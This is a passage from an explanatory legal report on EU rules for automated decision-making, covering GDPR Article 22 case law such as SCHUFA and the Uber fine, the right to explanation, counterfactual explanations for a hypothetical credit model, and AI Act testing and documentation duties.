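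The difference is large in practice, because people can't object to something they don't know about. PPC Land reports a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people were unaware of their right to have a person step in when software makes a decision about them. At the error rates in the earlier example, the lender refuses 7,500 people a year, of whom 4,500 would have repaid. If only one in ten of those 4,500 asked for a review, the other 4,050 would not get one.

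### When a credit score is already a decision

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) was mainly about who makes a decision when one company computes a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other firms. A bank refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weights of the inputs as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision.

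The Court of Justice rejected that argument and held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan.

The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not bind the agency that produced the score. The applicant could ask the bank how the agency had calculated the score, but the bank would not know.

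The Court gave no figure for how much reliance is "strong". Suppose the hypothetical lender buys its scores from an agency and an officer signs every refusal. If 150 of 1,000 applicants score above the threshold and the officer refuses 148 of them, the case looks much like SCHUFA. If she approves 50 of the 150 after reading their payslips, the score influences the outcome, but she often decides on other information. Most real cases will probably fall between these two, and national courts will have to judge them on their facts. A high rate of agreement between the officer and the score doesn't prove strong reliance, because an officer who never saw the score might refuse many of the same people.

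A credit agency whose score counts as a decision needs its own exception. The contract exception is hard to apply because the agency usually has no contract with the applicant. But Article 22 refers to a contract with "a" controller, so one could argue that the lender's contract is enough. The German court also doubted whether the national statute on credit scoring complied with EU law, and the Court of Justice left the German court to check this.

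Authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found that automated credit-scoring indicators violated the article. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their sites.

A lender that builds its own model is responsible for both the score and the refusal. A court would then ask directly whether the officer contributes enough that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. It would have little reason to be more lenient than the Court of Justice was in SCHUFA, because the applicant is in the same position.

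### When the human's part is too small to count

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision as one taken "without meaningful human involvement", which is closer to how courts and authorities read Article 22 than a literal reading of the word "solely". Under the literal reading, a company could avoid the article by having someone approve the machine's decisions without reviewing them.

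The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reading to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. The company said its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The Court of Appeal found that the employees' part had been little more than symbolic and that the decisions were therefore solely automated. It also found that the decisions affected the drivers significantly.

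After this ruling, a company needs evidence of what the person in the process did, because a court is unlikely to accept that person's presence alone. An officer at the lender who confirms 60 refusals an hour has one minute for each, which is hardly enough to form her own view. She could form one if she had 20 minutes, the whole file and the authority to approve the loan. Even if she still agreed with the software most of the time, that alone would not make her review symbolic.

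### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. The Dutch authority led the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, but the complaint came from France, where a human rights organisation had acted for 171 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority, which cooperated in the case, sets out which deactivations were at issue:

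| Reason for deactivation | Type of deactivation that the Dutch authority found to be automated |
|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary |
| Low customer ratings | Temporary and permanent |

The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives examples of what Uber's systems treated as suspected fraud: taking needless detours to raise the fare, or accepting trips without intending to complete them. The authority found that no human intervened in these decisions, and that they significantly affected drivers because blocked drivers could not earn money through the app. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the authority did not divide the fine between the two findings and acknowledged that Uber had since stopped the practice.

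The fine therefore concerns a simpler situation than the 2023 ruling. The Amsterdam judges had to weigh how much the reviewers contributed, whereas the authority found no reviewers. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", so a chance to complain afterwards was not enough.

Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding on drivers with low ratings. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. This second reply addresses how serious the suspensions were more than whether a person had approved them. Brevity is a fair point if a suspension lasts an hour, but a day-long suspension can take a full day's income from a driver who depends on the app.

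Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying that few drivers were affected and that it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure is not a full count of the people affected, because it covers only one of the years in question and leaves out everyone whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which looks extreme but overstates the amount per person affected. The authority has not published the total number of people affected.

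The size of the fine reflects the size of the company, because the GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion. The authority imposed a little under half of that. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion Meta received in 2023.

Uber has filed an appeal, so neither the findings nor the amount is final. It is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines, of €10 million and €290 million, that arose from the same French complaint. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that companies were challenging, or courts had annulled, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that authorities had announced. The Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

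### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 still has its original wording, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it. The proposal is part of a Digital Omnibus on data law, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that amended the AI Act in 2026. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which marks up the Commission's proposal, reproduces the proposed wording.

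The Commission wanted to replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22. Under the new text, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects could rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the same three exceptions applied. A new clause in the contract exception would allow automation to count as necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The paragraphs on safeguards and sensitive data would stay.

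Dropping the word "right" would change less than it seems to, because "only where" still bans every automated decision outside the exceptions, as the Court of Justice already held in SCHUFA. The new wording would also end any remaining argument that the ban applies only when people invoke it. Critics could reply that courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read a list of permitted cases more broadly.

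The new clause in the contract exception matters more. Under the present text, someone can argue that the lender's automatic refusals are not necessary because one and a half officers could review them. The new clause would defeat that argument. The lender would still have to provide human intervention on request, but if one in ten of the 7,500 refused applicants asked for it, the reviews would take 250 hours a year instead of 2,500.

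The Commission's stated reason is legal certainty, which is a reasonable concern. A person could make almost any decision that a machine now makes about people, so the contract exception would almost never apply if automation counted as necessary only when no person could decide instead. Some services, such as instant credit at an online checkout, also depend on speed, and customers may prefer an answer in seconds to a more careful one a week later.

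But if the possibility of human review never counts, the word "necessary" hardly limits automated decisions. The Commission's preamble would require the controller to choose the less intrusive of equally effective automated systems, but not to compare them with a human decision-maker. A better test would be whether human review is practical at a reasonable cost, given what is at stake. That test would probably allow instant decisions on small purchases and require review before a platform cuts off someone's income. It would also be less predictable, a problem the Commission wanted to avoid.

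European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, opposes the change and, in *The Digital Omnibus*, describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. A European Trade Union Institute study, summarised on the German news site netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*, concludes more broadly that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

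The Uber case gives that concern some support. PPC Land observes that the legal analysis would have been different if the Commission's text had been in force. The authority could not have relied on the argument that an employee could have checked each case first, although Uber would still have had to show that the deactivations were necessary for its contracts and that drivers could obtain human intervention. The Commission also proposed to let companies refuse requests for personal data that people make for purposes other than data protection. Companies might use this to refuse requests from drivers who want their data for a dispute about work. Requests of this kind helped to start the Dutch investigation.

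Member states initially resisted. On 20 February 2026, the presidency of the Council, the institution in which national governments negotiate EU law, circulated a revised draft. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), this draft removed the changes to the structure of Article 22, a move EDRi welcomed. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv called the Council's overall retreat on the GDPR a step in entirely the wrong direction.

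The retreat may have been only partial. In a later draft dated 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the preamble again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it also appears to keep the Commission's statement that a controller may automate a decision that a human could have taken. That statement would be weaker than a change to Article 22 itself, because a preamble guides how courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. It could still help a lender that wants to rely on the contract exception.

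The Council did not adopt a position in June. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a Czech industry association, reports that eight countries led by Germany asked for more time. Governments agreed on a negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), though Germany's reported objections concerned cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes how the mandate handles the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. The June draft is still a useful guide to the Council's thinking on automated decisions, but governments may have changed its wording before the October vote.

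The European Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, which largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart on the package. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must do so before it can start negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission.

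## What explanation is owed to the person affected, and how is it produced?

An applicant can make little use of her right to contest an automated refusal if she doesn't know the reasons for it. The GDPR also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this means how the system works in general or why she was refused.

### Does the GDPR give a right to the reasons for one decision?

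In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation". A year later Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that this misread the regulation. They argued that the GDPR requires only a general explanation of how a system works, and they rejected three possible grounds for a right to an explanation of a specific decision. A lender, for example, can explain what data its system uses and what its scores are for before or after it decides, but it can explain why it refused a particular applicant only afterwards.

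The list of safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR doesn't mention explanations. A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. The omission looks deliberate. The European Parliament had wanted the right in the article itself, the Council preferred the preamble, and the final text followed the Council.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about automated decisions around the time they collect the data. At that point a lender has not yet decided anything, so it has no reasons to give.

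The remaining ground, the right of access in Article 15, was harder to dismiss because an applicant can use it after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences". Under the 1995 directive, most member states had also limited a similar right to general information. But Wachter and colleagues accepted that courts might later require explanations as one of the "suitable" safeguards.

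Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, argued that Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR already contain a right to explanation, whether or not it is called that. In their view, the information has to be meaningful to the applicant, who presumably has no technical training, and should let her do something, such as contest the refusal or work out whether she has a discrimination claim. They thought a strict separation between general and specific explanations was misguided. They accepted that companies would have to change or stop using a technology that can't supply the information the law requires.

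The separation matters less for a simple model. Suppose the hypothetical lender uses a logistic regression with three inputs:

z = −1 − 0.05 × income + 0.1 × debt + 0.4 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. An applicant who earns €28,000, owes €8,000 and has missed one payment gets z = −1.2, which means a default risk of 23%. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, so it refuses her. If the lender published this formula and its threshold, she could work out why she was refused from a purely general explanation. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this for simple models that a company fully discloses. No readable description of a large neural network would let her do the same, so the dispute matters most to people assessed by opaque models.

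In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) thought that companies could provide meaningful information more easily than many people assumed, but warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives only the illusion of a remedy. Privacy law has often put too much of the burden on individuals. A refused applicant has to know that the right exists, ask for an explanation, understand it and then pursue a complaint.

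### What the Court of Justice decided

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of the argument in February 2025 with its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

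An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the agency had told her enough. When she challenged their decision, the court's expert concluded that the agency owed her the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which people receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

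The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, because they can't properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Even when the system is complex, the controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can tell which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

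This is close to the practical test that Selbst and Powles proposed. The CJEU cited Recital 71 but based the right on Article 15, so it did not have to treat a recital as binding. The law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) concludes that the judgment ends the debate about whether the right exists. That seems correct for decisions covered by Article 22.

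The words "actually applied" should rule out a surrogate model's explanation if it misdescribes the person's case. But CK could hardly have detected such an explanation by herself. The CJEU held that she could see the credit profile the agency had supplied to the operator, and that the agency had to explain why that profile differed from the result it had sent her. The court did not give her direct access to other people's scores, which would have helped her check the explanation.

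Under the CJEU's judgment, a counterfactual explanation is one possible way to comply, and a national court decides whether it is good enough. The CJEU wrote that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise states that this "could in particular be appropriate". A blog post on consumer law, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), overstates the judgment by presenting this as something controllers must explain.

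Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. CMS suggests that companies may now hesitate to claim secrecy, because it is unclear how well authorities will protect what they receive. On the day of the judgment, the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint in Sweden against a bank that had cited trade secrets when it refused to explain a mortgage rate.

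### The AI Act's separate right

If an officer reads the applicant's payslips and often departs from the score, the lender can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply and that it owes her no explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act could help her, because it also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the current text, which differs from the GDPR right in several ways:

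| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Solely automated | Made on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides |
| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

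Both rights apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 86, the person must also consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must be listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems on that list.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc, it therefore matters only to people who cannot get an explanation under the GDPR. Consumer credit law may narrow Article 86 further, because Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also deals with automated credit assessments, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* notes.

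It is unclear how much Article 86 requires a deployer to explain. The lender might tell the applicant that its model put her risk at 23% and that an officer refused her after reading her payslips. This arguably covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but she still wouldn't know why her score was 23%. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If courts apply the reasoning of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment to Article 86, the lender will have to explain the score as well.

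The start date of Article 86 is also uncertain. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and only the first three sections of Chapter III are postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a lender can argue that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system. This is probably the stronger argument, although an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 for the Annex III rules and doesn't mention Article 86.

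Under Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that retrains the same kind of model every year could argue that the design has not changed and that its system is still exempt.

The courts have not yet settled any of this. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) reports that in November 2024 a Sofia court sent the CJEU 17 questions about a customer who had not paid his phone bills and objected to the company's automatic calculation of fees. The CJEU's *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 December 2025* (2026) dismissed a second request in the same dispute because it contained too little information. Writing in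 May 2026, Smith described the first request and another, C-245/25, as undecided and thought that neither could yet succeed under Article 86 (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, 2026). The phone bill dispute is also a poor test case, since billing doesn't obviously fall under any of the uses in Annex III.

### General and specific explanations in practice

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published draft guidelines on explanations under the GDPR in April 2026, four months before it fined Uber partly for telling drivers too little. According to *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the authority wants organisations to give both a general and a specific explanation. This in effect turns the distinction that Wachter and colleagues drew into two duties.

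| | General explanation | Specific explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When | Without a request, usually before the decision | On request, after the decision |
| What it covers | All categories of data that the organisation may use, and the overall weight of each factor | The person's own data, the weight of each factor in her case, the steps and intermediate scores, and how the data led to the decision |
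| What the lender might write | "We estimate your risk of default from your income, debts and missed payments." | "We estimated your risk at 23% and refuse loans above 20%. Without your missed payment, the estimate would have been 17%." |

The lender's general text would also have to give the weights. The authority recommends a short overview with the decision, the person's rights and the most relevant data, followed by a fuller personal explanation for those who want it. It advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", citing an Amsterdam court that found them unclear. An organisation can limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system, but it needs a concrete reason and must tell the person that it has left something out and why.

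One of the authority's examples is weak. The authority suggests telling people that the loan amount and their income "play an important role in this decision". An approved applicant could receive the same sentence, and a refused one would not learn whether her income was too low by €500 or by €20,000. The authority also suggests telling people how their data would have to change to get a different outcome, which is more useful. It cautions that organisations may need to add information to either kind of explanation. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and the guidelines are not binding.

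### Calculating a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation identifies what Larus and colleagues call "the smallest change in the world" that would achieve the outcome the person wants. In the white paper's example, an applicant is refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one at £45,000. The lender can explain the refusal this way without publishing the model or requiring the applicant to understand it.

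Let x be the applicant's data, x′ a changed version of them, and f the decision rule. The counterfactual is the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approve

where d measures the distance between the two sets of data. For the lender's formula, a risk of 20% corresponds to z = −1.386. The applicant with z = −1.2 therefore needs to lower it by about 0.186, and she could do this in several ways:

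| Change | New value | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raise income by €3,730 | €31,730 | just under 20% |
| Reduce debt by €1,870 | €6,130 | just under 20% |
| Have no missed payment | 0 | 17% |

To decide which change is smallest, the lender has to compare euros of income with euros of debt. It could divide each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants, then add the results to get a distance. If incomes typically vary by €10,000 and debts by €4,000, the income change has a distance of 0.37 and the debt change 0.47, so the lender would tell her to earn more. If debts typically vary by €8,000, the debt distance falls to 0.23, and the lender would tell her to owe less. If the lender used the original figures but squared the distances before adding them, the smallest change would combine €2,270 more income with €730 less debt.

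For an opaque model, a program can replace the strict condition with a penalty and minimise

λ × (p(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

where p is the model's score and t is a target just below 20%. It starts with a small λ, which keeps x′ close to the applicant's real data, and raises it until the decision changes. The program may miss a smaller change elsewhere. For models of modest size, an exact solver like those in formal verification can prove that no smaller change exists.

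### How a correct counterfactual can mislead

A lender that gives only one counterfactual may leave out the most useful one. The applicant might easily be able to repay €1,870 from her savings but have no way to get a pay rise of €3,730. The lender could offer several different options, but this would reveal more about the model. Three exact counterfactuals would be enough to reconstruct the boundary between approval and refusal for the lender's three-input formula, as long as they included people with different numbers of missed payments. Reconstructing a large neural network's boundary would take far more counterfactuals, so this is mainly a concern for simple models, which are also the easiest for the lender to publish.

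Other counterfactuals require something impossible or unrealistic. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, and the person in the white paper's example would need a 50% pay rise. A lender can restrict the search to inputs that people can change, and limit the size of each change. It also has to keep related inputs consistent, as in a metamorphic test.

But a change the applicant cannot make can still be worth knowing about. If the missed payment was the bank's mistake, the third row of the table shows her that correcting the record would have got her the loan. A lender that reports only achievable changes would leave this out, and she needs it to contest the decision, even though it is useless as advice on what to do next.

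The advice can also go out of date. Suppose the applicant raises her income to €31,800 over the next year, but the lender retrains its model in that time and the constant in the formula changes from −1 to −0.9. Her risk is now 21.6%, and the lender refuses her again. The lender could have given her a target with a safety margin, such as the income at which the old model would have put her risk at 18%. That income would have been enough under the new model too, but the target would have been €34,330 instead of €31,730.

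Alternatively, the lender could promise to honour its advice for a year. If it earns €1,000 on a good loan and loses €4,000 on a bad one, as assumed earlier, it would lose about €80 on average by approving her at a risk of 21.6%. That seems a fair price for advice that people can rely on. The promise would cost more if many applicants improved their scores without becoming safer borrowers, for example by paying off a card with money from a relative that the lender doesn't know about.

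The most serious problem is that a correct and helpful explanation can hide an unlawful rule. Suppose the constant in the lender's formula is really −1.3, and the model adds 0.3 for everyone in the applicant's postcode area, where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. It is still correct to tell her that she would have got the loan with €3,730 more income. But she would also have got it with her present income if she lived elsewhere, because her risk would then have been 18%. If the lender leaves her address out of the explanation because it considers it something she can't reasonably change, she has no reason to suspect discrimination.

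An explanation like that would fail the test Selbst and Powles proposed and would be hard to reconcile with the CJEU's requirement that people can tell which of their data the controller used. The lender could avoid this by listing every input and giving two sets of counterfactuals, one limited to what the applicant can change and one that also covers what she can't. Even then, she would learn only how the postcode affected her own case. To show a disadvantage to a whole group, she would need other applicants' results, and neither Article 15 nor Article 86 gives her access to them.

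## What testing and records does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act requires the provider, before anyone uses the system, to look for faults that no single applicant can see, such as a disadvantage to a whole group. The provider must also record what it finds. These duties apply only to high-risk systems.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. First, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, which cover medical devices, toys and lifts, among other products. Second, a system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The listed uses include screening job applicants,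 deciding on public benefits and assessing creditworthiness.

The testing duties do not apply directly to self-driving cars, a main example for Larus and colleagues, because Annex I lists vehicle law in a separate section. According to the preamble of the Digital Omnibus on AI, matching requirements are expected to be added to the laws in that section "in due course".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the limits of each use. Under the draft, the hypothetical lender's model is high-risk if it helps to decide on ordinary loans, overdrafts or mortgages. It is not high-risk if the lender uses it only for travel loans or premium credit cards, which the Commission does not regard as essential. A system that only sets interest rates is also not high-risk, unless it is part of the system that assesses creditworthiness.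 This distinction is slight, because a lender can effectively refuse people a loan by quoting them a rate of 60%.

The exception for fraud detection is also broad. Software whose main purpose is to detect fraud is not high-risk under this heading, even if the lender uses its output in the credit assessment. A lender could therefore refuse someone a loan because of a false alarm from software that nobody had to test to the Act's standard.

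These guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft covers only classification, not the high-risk requirements. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) announced that guidance on those requirements would follow during the year, but in May the Commission still described it as future work.

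### The exemption for narrow tasks

A system with a use on the Annex III list escapes high-risk status if it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
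- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. Software that turns scanned payslips into text or flags incomplete forms could qualify, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" could not, because the label affects what the officer looks at. Software that makes a specific recommendation on a case never counts as merely preparatory.

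The exemption also does not cover any system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation or reliability. A credit model does this, so the lender's model is high-risk however small its part in the decision. The UK Home Office's visa streaming tool would presumably not have been exempt either if an EU country had used it, because it rated people's risk before any officer had looked at them.

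In the Commission's view, adding a human reviewer does not by itself change a system's classification either, because it cannot change what the system is for. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. If an officer often overrules the score, the lender's decisions may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the model is still high-risk under the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act makes human oversight a requirement for high-risk systems.

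Providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess the parts together if their joint output influences the decision. But providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to an authority on request. A wrong assessment could therefore go unnoticed until an authority checks it.

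### From the test plan to the monitoring plan

Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, requires a provider to identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before release, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Setting these in advance helps prevent a provider from calculating many measures and reporting only those on which its model did best.

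Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps against them, and identify gaps in the data. The lender's repayment records have a gap because they exclude everyone it refused. The lender must identify this gap and work out how to address it, but Article 10 doesn't prescribe a method, such as making test loans to people it would normally refuse.

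The provider must then write technical documentation under Article 11 and keep it for ten years. The documentation includes the metrics the provider used, possible discriminatory effects, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Dating and signing the reports makes it harder to change a threshold after seeing the result. The Digital Omnibus on AI lets smaller companies use a simplified form. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this option now extends to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

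Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system, but the Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. It doesn't expressly require a credit model to record each applicant's data and score.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. In the earlier example, the lender refuses an applicant in March and she complains in October. By then, the lender could have deleted the log of her case, unless another law required it to keep the log for longer. The documentation would still show how the lender had tested its model, but not necessarily what the model did with her application.

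Article 13 requires instructions for whoever uses the system. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the metric used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks. A software firm that sells a credit model might write that the model refused 10% of the borrowers in its test who repaid, and that the test included very few self-employed people. The instructions must include results for particular groups only "when appropriate", so a provider could omit unfavourable ones.

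Under Article 15, the system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and must perform consistently throughout its life. It should withstand errors in its inputs and attempts to manipulate it. Metamorphic tests and searches for small input changes that flip a decision are natural ways to check this, although the Act does not mention either.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release. A firm that sells credit models needs lenders to tell it who repaid, since it can't otherwise check whether the scores have become too low. The Commission was going to prescribe a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the Digital Omnibus on AI replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template. These are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

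### Which measure, what level, for which groups?

None of these articles specifies a measure, a passing score or a list of groups to compare. Suppose the lender decides beforehand that its model may refuse at most 12% of the borrowers who would repay, in every age group. Its test set contains 180 borrowers under 25 who repaid, and the model would have refused 20 of them, or 11%. The margin of error is nearly 5 percentage points, so the true rate could be almost 16%.

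The phrase "probabilistic thresholds" could mean that the 12% limit applies to the measured rate, in which case the model passes, or that the whole margin of error has to lie below 12%, in which case it fails. Under the stricter rule, even a model with a measured rate of 10% would pass only if the test included about 900 young borrowers who repaid.

The lender could also set its limit at 30% and pass easily. An authority might object that 30% is not "appropriate", but the Act contains no figure to support the objection. This vagueness is partly unavoidable, because the same articles apply to exam marking and border control, and no single number would suit them all. But it lets the company with the most to gain from a lenient limit set that limit itself.

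EU equality law narrows the choice of groups a little. It bans discrimination by sex and ethnic origin in access to services such as loans, so those groups are an obvious minimum. The law doesn't specify which of the conflicting fairness measures the lender should use to compare them.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare ethnic groups, the lender needs to know which applicants belong to them. Ethnic origin is sensitive data under the GDPR, so a company could find that one law tells it to look for discrimination while another keeps it from the data it needs. (Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so comparisons between men and women, or young and old, are easier.)

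The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for bias checks in exceptional cases. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For example, a lender that buys its credit model can now rely on the permission. The permission already applies, but the duty to check high-risk systems for bias begins only at the end of 2027. The article does not require the newly included companies to check for bias.

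The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also protect the data, restrict access to them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions protect applicants' privacy but can weaken the test. Suppose 2,000 applicants agree to state their ethnic origin, 200 of them belong to a minority, and the lender refuses about 15% of each group. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the lender could easily miss a gap of 3 points. With ten times as many people, the margin would fall below 2 points, but the lender would have to show that collecting ten times as much sensitive data was "strictly necessary". The ban on sharing also makes it harder for an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. And if the lender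 deletes the data after correcting one model, it has to collect them again to test the next.

### The standards that were meant to fill the gap

Lawmakers expected technical standards to turn words such as "appropriate" into requirements that engineers can apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has checked that the standard accurately reflects the Act.

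The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. According to slides in the files of the Council of the EU, progress was slow because the subject was new, the standards required consensus, and many experts had joined who had never drafted a standard.

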